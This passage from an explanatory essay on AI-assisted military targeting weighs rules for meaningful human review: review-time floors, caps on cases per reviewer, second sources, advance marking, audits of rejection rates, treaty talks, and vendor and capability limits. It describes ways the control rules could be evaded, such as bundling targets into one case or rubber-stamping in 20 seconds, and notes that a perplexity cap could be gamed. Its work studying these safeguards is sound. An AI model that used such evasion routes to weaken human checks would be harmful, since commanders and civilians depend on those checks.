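A minimum wait of five seconds per recommendation would still allow 5,760 approvals in an eight-hour shift. If the waits can run at the same time, there is no such limit, because sixty recommendations that arrive together would all be ready for approval five seconds later. The 20-second reviews reported from Gaza would have met this standard, since they lasted four times the minimum.

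A cap on cases would address volume directly. Suppose each reviewer may approve no more than four targets an hour. A force that wanted to strike 1,000 targets a day would need at least:

1,000 ÷ (4 × 24) ≈ 10.4 reviewers on duty

The cap would remove a commander's main reason to demand shorter reviews, though it wouldn't force anyone to think for the full fifteen minutes. Reviewers who spent 20 seconds on each target would sit idle for almost 59 minutes of every hour, and the force wouldn't strike any more targets than before. Under the five-second floor, by contrast, cutting a review from ten minutes to 20 seconds raises the possible output thirtyfold.

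Commanders could evade a cap by counting a list of 20 targets as one case. A good rule would count each place or person that the force intends to attack. It would also need to exempt missile defence, preferably based on a decision to switch the defences on rather than on the computer's label for each track.

### A second source

Another rule could require evidence from a different machine and different data. For the truck under the trees, radar data tracing a rocket back to that spot would count. A second program's analysis of the same drone video would not, nor would an intelligence report based on that video. Somebody would have to check where each piece of evidence came from, which is hard once software has merged the pieces.

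This rule would prevent some attacks. Often the drone's video is all the brigade has, and the launcher will be gone before any other information arrives. The commander would have to accept missing those targets or limit the rule to targets near civilians.

### Waiting longer when nobody can undo the act

Waits could also depend on whether people can reverse the decision. Software might be allowed to jam a radio immediately, since an operator can switch the jammer off, while a strike on a building would have to wait an hour. But a wait helps only if new evidence arrives or someone uses the time to look. Its length also has to depend on how soon the target could move. An hour's wait makes little difference to a strike on a warehouse, but it would rule out a strike on a launcher that leaves after twenty minutes.

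The table applies each rule to three cases from the earlier discussion. The entries are judgements about what would probably have happened.

| Rule | Tornado, 2003 | Reviews reported in Gaza | School in Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-second floor | Exempt | No change | No change |
| Four cases an hour | No change, since there was one track | Fewer targets or more reviewers | More time, useful only if reviewers looked outside the database |
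| Second source | No shot, unless silence on the radio counted as evidence | Fewer people wrongly marked | A recent image would probably have revealed the school |
| Longer wait | Exempt | More time for checks | No change unless someone checked |

Requiring a second source works best in these cases because most of the mistakes came from bad information that reviewers never compared with anything else. The rule is dangerous in air defence, where a crew that must wait for a second sensor may die if the missile is real. Capping the number of cases per reviewer is the better remedy for haste. A force could combine the two rules by setting the cap low enough that reviewers have time to look for a second source.

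### Marking decisions in advance

In 2026, a writer on a NATO portal proposed that commanders mark in advance which decisions nobody may rush. Publishing the proposal there didn't make it NATO policy.

The brigade's commander might mark any strike within 300 metres of a house and any target whose file is more than a year old. Unmarked decisions could go ahead quickly. The commander would choose these categories on a quiet day, when no launcher is about to drive away. A later order to clear sixty trucks an hour would not apply to the marked decisions.

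Marking also lets a force spend its reviewers' time where it matters most. Suppose a tenth of 1,000 daily targets are marked and get an hour each, while the rest get five minutes:

(100 × 60 + 900 × 5) ÷ 60 = 175 hours

That is about seven reviewers on duty at all times, compared with 21 if every target got half an hour. The saving is real only if the rules mark the right targets. A rule about old files would have marked the school in Minab, but a rule about known schools would not have, because the database listed the site as military.

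The marks also work only if commanders are willing to keep them. A commander who can remove a mark during a battle will be tempted to, so the rules could require a written reason and a superior's agreement. Even if commanders keep the marks, they cannot add time when a missile is already on its way.

Units could try this without waiting for a new national policy. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, offers five draft procedures for units that use AI in targeting, in part because formal doctrine does not yet include them. Amoroso and colleagues would prefer a treaty that requires better design, clear responsibilities and training against automation bias, but would accept national doctrine and military manuals if states can't agree on a treaty. A manual is quicker to write than a treaty, but the next commander can change it much more easily.

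### International talks

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts had three years to develop recommendations before the convention's review conference in November 2026. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, reports that views were still sharply divided when the experts met in March. Several states wanted a binding requirement for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life.

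By September the draft no longer required a person to check a target before a strike, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN's *США та росія послабили правила для бойового ШІ* (2026). The headline attributes this weakening to the United States and Russia. Without that check, a minimum review time would have nothing to apply to. The convention works by consensus, so either country could also block a treaty.

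The ICRC has called for binding rules on autonomous weapons since 2021. It wants states to ban those that target people and those whose effects users can't predict. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit how long they operate, the area they cover and the number of attacks they make, and would require that users can intervene in time wherever feasible. These limits would protect judgement before a weapon's release more than judgement about each target. An officer can think seriously about what might go wrong with a drone that can make only two attacks in the next half-hour, but not with one that may attack anything in a province for a month.

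Countries have also tried voluntary declarations. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed an American-led declaration on responsible military use of AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. A separate summit on responsible military AI, part of a series known as REAIM, met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its non-binding principles and that the United States and China did not. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed the document from the previous summit in Seoul.

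### How anyone could check

An army that adopts a time rule has to decide when the clock starts. Viteznik notes that slow communications already delay many military systems. If that delay counted towards the five-second wait, the wait could be over before the recommendation reached the officer's screen. The clock should start when the officer can see both the recommendation and the evidence.

A log can then record how long the officer took and which images the officer opened. It can't show whether the officer was thinking or watching the seconds pass. The rate of rejections says more. Suppose a tenth of the recommendations are wrong and a careful reviewer catches half of those. The reviewer should reject about one in twenty, and the chance of seeing no rejections in 100 independent cases would be:

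0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

An auditor who found 100 approvals in a row would have good reason to ask questions.

Outsiders could check a claim about careful review by turning round the staffing formula used for the Iran campaign. With R reviewers on duty and N targets a day, the average review can last no longer than:

t = 24 × R ÷ N

With five reviewers and 1,000 targets, that is about seven minutes per target. This is a maximum, and the reviewers may have spent far less. But a government could publish both numbers after a campaign without naming a single target or revealing how its software works.

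Checking whether a rival complies is much harder. The ICRC points out that a weapon could become autonomous through a software update or a change in doctrine. An inspector who saw that a drone needed human permission to attack could not know whether it still did the next day. An army will therefore not slow down its missile defences because an enemy has promised to do the same. Rules about strikes on fixed targets are more promising, because a force that follows them gives up little even if its enemy cheats.

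### Who decides what a model may do

The companies that make the models could also set limits, as Anthropic tried to do. It wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) recounts. Hegseth then moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to bar military contractors from working with it.

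In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

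The government's concern is reasonable, because an army can't rely on a tool that a company might switch off during a battle, and voters can't remove a chief executive as they can a president. The company may know better than its customer where the model fails. Beyond that knowledge, it has little to bargain with, because the White House memorandum directs agencies to make sure that no vendor can block or disable a system on which troops depend. Agencies must generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, with exceptions of up to a year.

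Neither of Anthropic's limits covered the speed of review. If the government had accepted both, staff could still have used Claude to rank 1,000 targets and approved each in 20 seconds, because a person would have made the final decision. Vendors could offer a more relevant safeguard by building software that shows the evidence first or records review times, and the military could ask for these features in its contracts.

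### Slowing the models themselves

Rules about review give people more time to make each decision but not to learn each new model. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested using perplexity as the measure.

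Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing his company's own perplexity figures and offering to work together. But he argued that companies could easily game the measure. It also misses much of what makes a model capable, so a limit on perplexity would push companies to improve their models through more reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and falls outside the limit.

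A more basic problem for armies is that a cap on ability doesn't limit the number of releases. Companies could stay below it and still issue a new model every month, each with its own unfamiliar faults. Officers would benefit only if the cap also led companies to replace their models less often.

An army could get the same benefit by skipping some versions, but an enemy might then be using a newer one. A general slowdown would reduce that risk only if it included the companies that supply the enemy.

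Also on 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China and Russia, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

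A promise of human oversight could be as flexible as "appropriate levels of human judgment". Requiring disclosure of incidents might achieve more if the rule covered armed forces, which often keep such records secret. After the reported AI-assisted strikes in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon could not determine whether its staff had used AI. A duty to report incidents would at least require it to record whether they had, and how long someone had looked at the target.
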